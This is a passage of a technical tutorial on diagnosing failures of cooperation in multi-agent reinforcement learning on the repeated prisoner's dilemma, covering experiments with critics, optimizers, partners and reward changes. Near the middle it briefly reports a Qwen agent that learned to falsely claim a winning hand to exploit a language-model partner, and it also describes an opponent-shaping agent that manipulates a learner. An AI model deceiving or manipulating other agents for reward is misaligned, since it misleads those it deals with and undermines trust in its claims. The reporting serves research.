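All the weights start at zero, which is the best value for each $u_i$ but not for any $v_j$. Suppose that there are 10,000 weights and changing only one of them can improve the result. If we test pairs of opposite steps of length 0.1 in random directions, about 99% of the pairs show a fall on both sides, and the largest gain among 1,000 pairs would be a few thousandths. A step of the same length in the right direction along the one useful weight gains 0.39. Noisy measurements would hide the small gains from random steps, so the point would look like a maximum.

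### How many games a reliable reading takes

Measurement noise can look like structure in the landscape. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) used different amounts of sampled play to plot the same region of the landscape for a simulated humanoid robot. With as little play as training normally uses, the surface looked jagged and good points were indistinguishable from bad ones, but with much more play it was fairly smooth. In a related comparison, they used a million state–action pairs, or individual moves, for each point.

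The slope must also be estimated carefully. RL algorithms typically estimated it from about 2,000 moves, and Ilyas and colleagues found that these estimates had a poor, sometimes zero or negative, correlation with one based on ten million moves. They also found that late in training, a step that improved the surrogate objective, the quantity the algorithm maximises, often lowered the true return. The researcher should therefore plot the return rather than the training objective.

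*Cliff Diving* (Sullivan, Terry and colleagues, 2022) mapped the landscapes of 27 standard RL environments, using at least 200,000 moves per point, or one to two million for some games with rare rewards. A typical map had 31 by 31 points, so it took at least 192 million moves. For the perturbation test, Ahmed and colleagues evaluated each setting of the weights about 1,000 times, with 512 games per evaluation.

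The repeated dilemma is less demanding to evaluate, but a few games per point are still not enough. When two coin-tossers play, the return of a single game has a standard deviation of 4.4. With ten such games at each of 11 points on a flat line, the highest and lowest averages would typically differ by about 4.4, which is four times the real fall on the solo curve. With 1,000 games per point, the difference would be about 0.44.

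Measuring a slope from a pair of perturbations takes more games. At the coin-tossing weights, the slope for CC is −0.84, so steps of 0.1 either way produce a difference of only 0.17. Measuring that difference with a standard error a quarter of its size takes about 22,000 games at each of the two points. For memory-one policies, the exact formula makes sampling unnecessary, so an apparent barrier in the five-weight network can't be noise.

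### What lies outside the neighbourhood

Even exact measurements along random directions from the distilled weights can miss what an RL update would do, because the update does not move in a random direction. Sullivan and colleagues often found cliffs along the gradient, where the return held steady or rose briefly and then dropped sharply. Random directions frequently missed these cliffs. To test whether the cliffs affected training, they compared 12 networks near cliffs with 12 others after a few training steps. In one setting, A2C, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, lost 4% of its return near cliffs and gained 2.3% elsewhere. PPO, which limits how much each update can change the policy, was almost unaffected.

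Rahn and colleagues measured this sensitivity by applying many different single updates to the same network and recording the return after each one. Policies with similar average returns differed widely in how much their returns varied after an update. For some, up to about 10% of the updates cut the return to less than half its most common value. *Moments Matter* (Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer, 2026) used the same measure on Walker2D, a two-legged robot. The standard deviation of the return after an update was 799 for PPO and 196 for a modified version with a comparable average return. In HalfCheetah, PPO had the lower standard deviation, 265 compared with 413.

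The training method also affects the width of the neighbourhood. Nisioti and colleagues compared PPO with evolution strategies, which score many randomly perturbed copies of a network and move its weights toward the better ones. Evolution strategies found wider neighbourhoods than PPO in every setting tested. PPO's neighbourhoods were as narrow along its updates as in random directions, while those of one PPO variant were about twice as wide along its updates. A wide neighbourhood around distilled weights may therefore result from distillation.

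None of these landscape studies involved two learning agents. Sullivan and colleagues suggested multi-agent landscapes as future work in 2022, and Jabs and colleagues still listed the connectivity of policy-optimization paths as future work in 2026. The solo and joint curves for the dilemma are easy to calculate, but no one has published measurements of how they usually look in larger games.

Neither interpolation from the defecting weights nor perturbation of the distilled ones follows the route RL takes from random weights. A line from the starting weights to the distilled ones comes a little closer. When the five-weight network starts with all weights at zero, the joint return rises along this line from 22.5 to 29.0, but the agent's own return falls from 22.5 to 21.8 if its partner keeps tossing a coin. RL doesn't follow the line in either direction, because its first step lowers all five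 weights. Even if the neighbourhood of tit-for-tat is wide and smooth, runs from such a start would still move away from it.

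## Retraining with the start, the partner or the reward changed

Restarting RL from the distilled weights shows whether its updates preserve cooperation. If they do, the original run failed to reach a cooperative policy that RL can keep. If cooperation collapses, the agent's return during the collapse helps to identify the cause. Other experiments repeat the original training with a different partner, reward or network.

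### Resuming RL from the distilled weights

The researcher loads the distilled weights into both agents and runs the original RL algorithm with the original reward, discount factor and budget. The researcher repeats this with many random seeds and counts how often the agents still cooperate at the end. Several students are better than one, in case one has unusual weights.

Running RL from perturbed copies of the distilled weights measures how far from the distilled policy it can start and still end in cooperation. In the five-weight network, the weight for CD must rise from −4.6 to about −1.05, a change of 77%, before tit-for-tat forgives so often that defecting against it earns more reward than cooperating. If cooperation collapses after a perturbation of only 10%, the likely cause is the training procedure.

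When both agents learn, a fall in one agent's return can come from its own changes or from its partner's. A second version of the test therefore trains only one agent and keeps its partner frozen at the distilled policy. The researcher saves the agent at regular intervals and measures each saved copy's return when paired with the frozen partner.

| Agent's behaviour | Return against the frozen partner | Likely cause | Example |
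|---|---|---|---|
| Stops cooperating | Rises | Incentives | Partner always cooperates: return goes from 29.9 to 49.4 |
| Stops cooperating | Falls | Unstable optimization | Partner plays tit-for-tat: return goes from 29.0 to 14.6 |
| Changes only off-path | Constant | Drift | Partner plays error-free tit-for-tat: return stays at 30 |
| Keeps cooperating | Constant or slightly higher | The original run never arrived | Partner plays tit-for-tat: return stays at 29.0 or above |

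The first, second and fourth examples assume that 1% of moves go wrong. A return that falls and then rises above its starting value belongs in the first row, because the agent found a better strategy. The gain can be small, as it is for always-defect against Pavlov, so each evaluation needs enough games to detect it.

Drift doesn't show up in the rate of cooperation, so to detect it the researcher must record the agent's action probabilities in all five situations. Freezing the partner also makes drift harmless, because the partner keeps retaliating however forgiving the agent becomes. If cooperation survives with a frozen partner but collapses when both agents learn, both may have drifted until defection brought more reward than cooperation.

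### The untrained critic

A collapse right after the restart may come from an untrained critic rather than from the cooperative policy. The critic is a second network that many RL algorithms use to estimate the return from each situation. Distillation trains only the policy, so the critic is still untrained when RL resumes.

PPO usually combines rewards and the critic's estimates $V$ into an advantage, which measures how much better a move turned out than expected:

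$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\big(r_{t+l}+\gamma V(s_{t+l+1})-V(s_{t+l})\big).$$

The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, determines how much weight later rewards receive relative to the critic's estimates. If an untrained critic gives the same estimate in every situation, its terms add up to a constant, and the only part that depends on the agent's moves is

$$\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l r_{t+l}.$$

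RL then trains the agent as if the discount factor were $\gamma\lambda$. Two tit-for-tat players need a discount factor of at least 2/3 to keep cooperating, so with $\gamma=0.9$ the update favours defection whenever $\lambda$ is below 0.74. Defecting would lower the agent's return, but the agent would appear to have responded to an incentive. A common setting, $\lambda=0.95$, avoids this problem in this game, but may not if retaliation comes much later.

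With $\lambda=1$ the critic's errors cancel on average, but they still add noise. With Foerster and colleagues' payoffs, mutual cooperation earns −1 per round, so a critic that starts at zero overestimates returns and every move gets an advantage of about −10. If the agent cooperates 99% of the time after CC, a batch of 100 such moves has a 37% chance of containing no defection, and the update from that batch can only make cooperation less likely.

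Q-learning has a related problem because the network's outputs are estimates of return. Suppose distillation gives the preferred move an output of 4.6 in every situation and the other move an output of 0. This reproduces tit-for-tat's probabilities, but the true return after CC is near 30. The first training targets after CC are 3 + 0.9 × 4.6 = 7.1 for cooperating and 5 + 0.9 × 4.6 = 9.1 for defecting, so Q-learning immediately begins to favour defection. Starting estimates also matter without distillation. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) found in simulations that Q-learners with pessimistic starting estimates cooperated less across the whole range of games and settings.

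### Early collapse in practice

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) documented such a failure in language models that solve mathematics problems. The critic started as a network that scored finished answers and gave low scores to unfinished ones. Its estimate therefore rose as an answer grew, which made the early words look better than they were. The model learned to write shorter answers, and its accuracy fell as soon as RL began.

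To fix this, Yuan and colleagues froze the policy and trained the critic on the policy's own answers before starting RL. On AIME, this pretraining raised PPO's score from 5.6% to 29.4%, and also using $\lambda=1$ to train the critic raised it to 41.9%. GRPO, which has no critic, scored 35.8%. They observed that a well-matched critic matters more when the starting policy is stronger, which is a warning for anyone who restarts RL from a policy that already cooperates.

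The same thing can happen to simulated robots. In *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues trained policies to imitate an expert and then continued training them with PPO. In two of the three tasks whose training curves they plot, the return fell below the expert's level during the first 200,000 steps. Pretraining the critic prevented this in some environments. They pretrained it on the imitator's own episodes, because an imperfect imitator's returns differ from the expert's. In three of their 15 tasks, pretraining the critic did not speed up learning.

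A critic's explained variance is a useful check before the policy starts to change. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a critic no better than always predicting the average return, and negative for a worse one. In *T1* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, an untrained critic's explained variance started at −33.6 and was below zero in 30 of 58 logged steps. After a warm-up, explained variance stayed between 0.71 and 0.86. Two error-free cooperators always earn the same return, so this measure is undefined for them. In the dilemma, comparing the critic's estimates with the exact returns in all five situations is a better check.

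*EVPO* (2026) tested two controls on puzzle games. One trained the critic alone for 200 steps, and the other replaced the critic's estimates with the batch's average return for the first 25 or 50 steps. Both improved on ordinary PPO, although the comparisons used only one seed. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) reports that an untrained critic caused immediate collapse, and that either a warm-up or a suitable starting value for the critic's output prevented it.

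The warm-up can fail too. *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that a critic's estimates collapsed to extreme negative values during warm-up when its targets included an entropy bonus and the policy was nearly deterministic. That study used continuous actions, whose entropy has no lower limit. With two moves, entropy stays between 0 and 0.69, so this particular collapse can't occur, but the researcher should still use the same target for the warm-up and the later training.

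### Optimizer, step size and exploration

Many RL runs use Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's average gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. When these averages are newly reset, the first step moves every weight by about the same amount. At the tit-for-tat weights, the gradient for CC is 24 times the gradient for DD, but Adam at first moves both weights about equally. If the gradient estimates are noisy, the weights for rarely visited situations, which are where the policy retaliates, then move almost at random.

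Keeping Adam's averages from distillation can be worse. The gradients at the end of distillation are very small, so Adam divides the first RL gradients by too small a number. With Adam's usual settings, the steps can grow to more than six times the learning rate. It is safer to reset the averages and freeze the weights for a few hundred updates while Adam collects new averages.

Repeating the test with a tenth of the step size, over a longer run, helps to separate the causes. An agent with an incentive to defect still moves toward defection, only more slowly, whereas a collapse caused by oversized steps should disappear. Lerer and Peysakhovich found that the learning rate affected the speed of convergence in the repeated dilemma much more with plain gradient descent than with Adam.

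Restarting the original exploration schedule can also cause a collapse. Many algorithms begin with frequent random moves, which are harmless in a random network but disrupt a cooperative one. If both players move at random in more than about 37% of rounds, an agent gains by defecting against a tit-for-tat partner that is about to cooperate, because the partner's next move no longer depends strongly enough on the agent's current move. The researcher should resume training twice, once with the exploration rate from the end of the original run and once with the rate from its start.

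### Forgetting how to retaliate

Policies can also lose behaviour that they rarely use. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) divide a task into situations the agent meets early and often and situations it reaches only later. As RL adjusts the policy for the first group, it changes weights that both groups share, and the policy gets worse in the second group.

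A network trained to imitate a rule-based program for NetHack, a complex dungeon game, scored over 5,000 points but rarely left the first level. Ordinary RL made it worse, and it never recovered. With kickstarting, which penalises departures from the original policy in situations the agent currently visits, it reached more than 10,000 points. In a robot task, a network's success rate fell to zero after 100,000 steps, even though it still gave high probability to some of the correct actions.

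In the dilemma, the behavior that could similarly be forgotten is the response to defection, which two cooperators hardly ever need. The five-weight network, which has a separate weight for each situation, can't forget it this way, but a larger network can. Suppose that the larger network cooperates with probability $1/(1+e^{-(b+wx)})$, where $x$ is 1 after the partner cooperates and 0 after it defects. Tit-for-tat then needs a $b$ of about −4.6 and a $w$ of about 9.2. An update that makes cooperation after CC more likely raises $b$ as well as $w$, which makes the agent more likely to cooperate after its partner defects.

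Kickstarting would not help here, because cooperating agents don't visit the situations in which they would retaliate. Wołczyk and colleagues saw the same problem with a puzzle deep in the NetHack dungeon. Replaying stored situations from the expert's games preserved the skill better, and in the dilemma the stored set can contain CD, DC and DD.

This kind of penalty changes what the agent maximises, so any cooperation that survives may depend on the penalty. The researcher should apply it only to the off-path situations, so that the agent can still defect without penalty at the start and after CC. If cooperation survives with this limited penalty and collapses without it, the agents probably forgot how to retaliate.

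Training from a pretrained start collapses often enough that a single failed restart is weak evidence about incentives. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a Minecraft-playing agent whose training collapsed after initial progress when its developers removed a penalty for departing from the pretrained policy. *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* (2025) describes severe drops in performance early in fine-tuning that the usual stabilising methods don't fully prevent.

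### Changing the reward

If the researcher gives each agent the sum of both players' rewards, their interests no longer conflict. Mutual cooperation is worth 6 per round, one defection 5 and mutual defection 2, so cooperating is better whatever the partner does. From the coin-tossing start, the first RL step is +0.50 for the opening move and +1.13 for each of the other four situations. With individual rewards, all five steps were negative.

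All five weights rise, including those for CD and DD, so the agents learn to cooperate unconditionally. Summed reward never favours retaliation, because a defection lowers the total in the current round and, if the partner reciprocates, in later rounds too. Success in this test therefore shows that RL can reach mutual cooperation in the network, but not that it can reach tit-for-tat.

Piche and colleagues ran this experiment with the language model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct in a game called Trust-and-Split. In each round, two players divide ten coins. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each at 1. They exchange messages, and then each claims a number of coins. If the claims total more than ten, the players share the coins in proportion to their claims.

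Honest players can give all the coins to whoever values them more, which earns each player an average of 50 per round. If both always claim everything, each gets five coins per round, worth 50 or 5, so the average is 27.5. Each result below is the average of eight runs, each scored over 256 games.

| Agent trained with | Partner trained with | Agent's reward | Partner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
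| Individual reward | Individual reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed reward | Summed reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed reward | Individual reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Individual reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Summed reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The first two rows come from the same model and RL algorithm, so neither the network's capacity nor a general inability of RL to learn the game explains the defection under individual reward. In the third row, agents trained with summed reward keep giving coins to a partner that takes everything, so RL with summed reward did not produce a reciprocal policy.

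In the table, a selfish agent earns 50.6 against a summed-reward agent and a cooperative agent earns 49.9, so the measured gain from exploiting a cooperator is only 0.7. In theory, a player that always claims everything would gain 2.5. Against a selfish partner, switching from cooperation to selfishness gains 10. Avoiding exploitation is therefore a much stronger reason to defect in this game than profiting from a cooperator.

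All the runs started from a pretrained and instruction-tuned model. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the models at first earned more than the reward for mutual defection, but they lost that advantage during training with individual reward. In Trust-and-Split, the Qwen models' rewards rose briefly above the selfish level before collapsing. This resembles a resumption test, but the models had not started with a policy that reliably retaliated. The positive results also apply only to pretrained starts.

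The test is more informative with an intermediate reward, in which each agent receives its own reward plus $k$ times its partner's. In the running example, the first step from the coin-tossing start moves towards cooperation once $k$ exceeds 0.43. Once $k$ exceeds 0.67, cooperating is better whatever the partner does. If cooperation appears at about these values, the individual reward is enough to explain the original failure. If the agents still defect at $k=1$, something else is preventing cooperation.

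### Changing the partner

The fourth row of the table comes from Advantage Alignment, a modified RL method that takes the partner's interests into account. It replaces the agent's advantage $A^1_t$ with

$$A^1_t+\beta\gamma A^2_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k ,$$

where $A^2_t$ is the partner's advantage. If the agent has recently done better than usual, the extra term reinforces moves that help the partner. If it has recently done worse, the term reinforces moves that hurt the partner. This encourages reciprocity. With $\beta=0$, the method becomes ordinary RL, and all three runs that Piche and colleagues tried with this setting ended in selfish play.

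They then froze the agents trained with Advantage Alignment and trained new Qwen agents against them, using ordinary RL and individual reward. The new agents learned to cooperate. The model, the algorithm and the agent's own reward were the same as in the runs that ended in defection, so the change of partner caused the cooperation.

Freezing the partner did not prevent exploitation when the partner was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger language model that did not reliably retaliate. The Qwen agent began to exploit it after about 50 training steps. Sometimes the agent falsely claimed that its hand had won, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim. The two experiments suggest that individual reward leads to cooperation if the partner reciprocates and to exploitation if it doesn't.

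The cooperating agents may still have learned to cooperate unconditionally, which is also a best response to a reciprocating partner. Playing them against a defector would test this. The published result is an average over eight runs, and two of the eight Advantage Alignment agents in this game had become selfish. If those two were among the frozen partners, the average includes some exceptions.

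In the two selfish runs, the probabilities that the model assigned to its own text when generating it stopped matching those used in the updates. The updates got worse, and the model began to break the required answer format. A researcher who looked only at the final rewards would probably have attributed the results to the incentive to defect.

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) found the same basic failure with a different model and algorithm in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*. They used PPO to train two copies of Gemma-2-2b-it, a model with about 2 billion parameters, on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and both learned to defect. PPO uses a critic. Piche and colleagues instead compared each game with others from the same random seed, and they also got mutual defection, so an untrained critic can't be a necessary cause.

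Garcia Segura and colleagues also replaced one of the learners with a shaper, an agent that learns how its play affects the other agent's later updates. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper led the ordinary learner into a pattern of play that the shaper could exploit. In cooperative games, it led both agents to better outcomes. A partner can therefore make a learner cooperate even when cooperating doesn't benefit it, so the researcher should check the learner's return as well as its rate of cooperation.

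### Changing the network or its inputs

The last kind of experiment keeps the payoffs fixed and changes the network. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) placed 900 agents on a grid, where each played the prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. A single deep Q-network chose each agent's move based on the last moves of that agent and its neighbours. Mutual cooperation gave each agent a reward of 1, and mutual defection gave 0. An agent always gained $D$ by defecting instead of cooperating, and Weng and Lee varied $D$ from 0.10 to 0.40.

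The agents explored by choosing moves with probabilities proportional to $e^{Q/\tau}$, where $Q$ is the estimated return of a move and $\tau$ is a temperature that fell during training. Agents that explored more in training cooperated less afterwards, even with the payoffs fixed. This held across 30 seeds and several choices of network size, discount factor and optimizer. Weng and Lee conclude that incentives alone don't explain the collapse in cooperation, and attribute it to a shared network that can't keep cooperative and defecting behaviour separate.

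The payoffs allow cooperation. Suppose every agent cooperates only if it and all its neighbours cooperated in the last round. An agent that defects gains $D$ once, and then its neighbours defect forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, defecting lowers its total discounted reward for every $D$ in the range tested. One hidden neuron can represent this policy, and the network had 96.

But fixed payoffs don't mean fixed incentives, because exploration changes how the neighbours behave. If one agent's cooperation raises each neighbour's chance of cooperating in the next round by $r$, the agent gains about $0.99\,r(1+D)$ in that round, at a cost of $D$. Counting only that round, cooperation pays if

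$$r>\frac{D}{0.99\,(1+D)},$$

which is about 0.20 when $D=0.25$. Now suppose that a neighbour's estimates favour cooperation by 0.2 after the agent cooperates and defection by 0.2 after it defects. At a temperature of 0.1, $r$ is 0.76 and cooperation pays. At a temperature of 1, $r$ is 0.10 and it doesn't. The payoffs and the network are the same in both cases.

High exploration early in training could therefore teach the agents, correctly, that defection earns more. They could then stay in mutual defection even after exploration falls. Judged by where the agents end up, this would be an optimization failure, but incentives would have led them there.

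Weng and Lee offer two experiments in support of their explanation. In the first, they divided the agents at random into ten groups, each with its own network. Cooperation in these groups declined less steadily as exploration increased and partly recovered when exploration was high. But the groups cooperated much less overall. If sharing a network were the main obstacle, less sharing should have produced more cooperation. Because the groups started so much lower, Weng and Lee defined collapse as a cooperation rate below 0.15 for the groups and below 0.55 for the single network.

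Controlling every agent with one network may even help cooperation, because an update toward cooperation changes all the neighbours at the same time. The shared table of the Q-learners that Bertrand and colleagues studied has a similar effect. Separate groups lose some of that coordination.

The second experiment gave the network two more inputs, the current temperature and the stage of training. With both, cooperation no longer declined as exploration increased. With the temperature alone, cooperation fell below the original level when exploration was high. The inputs therefore matter, but the results are consistent with either explanation. A network that receives the temperature as an input can learn a separate policy for times when the neighbours' moves are mostly random, so what it learns then need not harm its later policy.

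Weng and Lee's measurements of the network's internals don't settle the question either. Cooperative and defecting moves became harder to distinguish in the hidden layer, but distinguishing them is of little use to a network that has learned to defect almost everywhere. The average difference between the two moves' estimated returns also shrank toward zero. At the evaluation temperature of 0.1, a difference of zero would produce 50% cooperation, and a rate of 20% requires a difference of about 0.14 in favour of defection. They describe one check as greedy, but it used a temperature of 1, which by their formula makes moves more random than in the usual evaluation.

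A frozen-partner test would separate the explanations. The researcher would save the neighbours' policies and the temperature at several points in a high-exploration run, then calculate whether one agent earns more against those policies by cooperating or by defecting. If defecting earns more, incentives contributed to the collapse. If cooperating earns more and the same network still learns to defect, the problem lies in the network or its training.

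### A table of diagnoses

The first two experiments start from the distilled weights, and the others repeat the original training with one change. The last column assumes the researcher has applied the controls for the critic, optimizer, step size and exploration.

| Experiment | Result | Supports | Rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume RL, partner frozen | Agent defects and its return rises | Incentives | That this policy is a best response to itself |
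| | Agent defects and its return falls | Unstable optimization or forgetting | That this departure was a response to incentives |
| | Off-path behaviour changes at constant return | Drift | That the change itself brought a gain |
| | Agent keeps cooperating | The original run failed to arrive | That RL can't keep cooperation with this partner |
| Resume RL, both agents learn | Cooperation survives | The original run failed to arrive | That this RL recipe always destroys cooperation |
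| | Cooperation collapses, though it survived with a frozen partner | Drift, or another effect of learning together | That cooperation with a fixed partner ensures stability |
| Original start, frozen reciprocating partner | Agent cooperates | The original partner's behaviour caused the failure | That RL can't learn to cooperate in this network |
| | Agent defects and earns less than a cooperator would | Optimization failure | That the original partner was the only obstacle |
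| | Agent defects and earns more than a cooperator would | Incentives: the partner is exploitable | That the frozen partner deters defection |
| Original start, summed reward | Agents cooperate | Individual reward contributed to the failure | That the network can't represent, or RL can't reach, mutual cooperation |
| | Agents defect | Optimization failure or limited capacity | That individual reward was the only obstacle |
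| New network or inputs, same payoffs | Cooperation rises | The network, its inputs or the partners' changed behaviour | That the payoffs alone caused the failure |
| | Cooperation rises even with the partners frozen at the same policies | Representation or optimization | That the partners' changed behaviour explains the whole rise |
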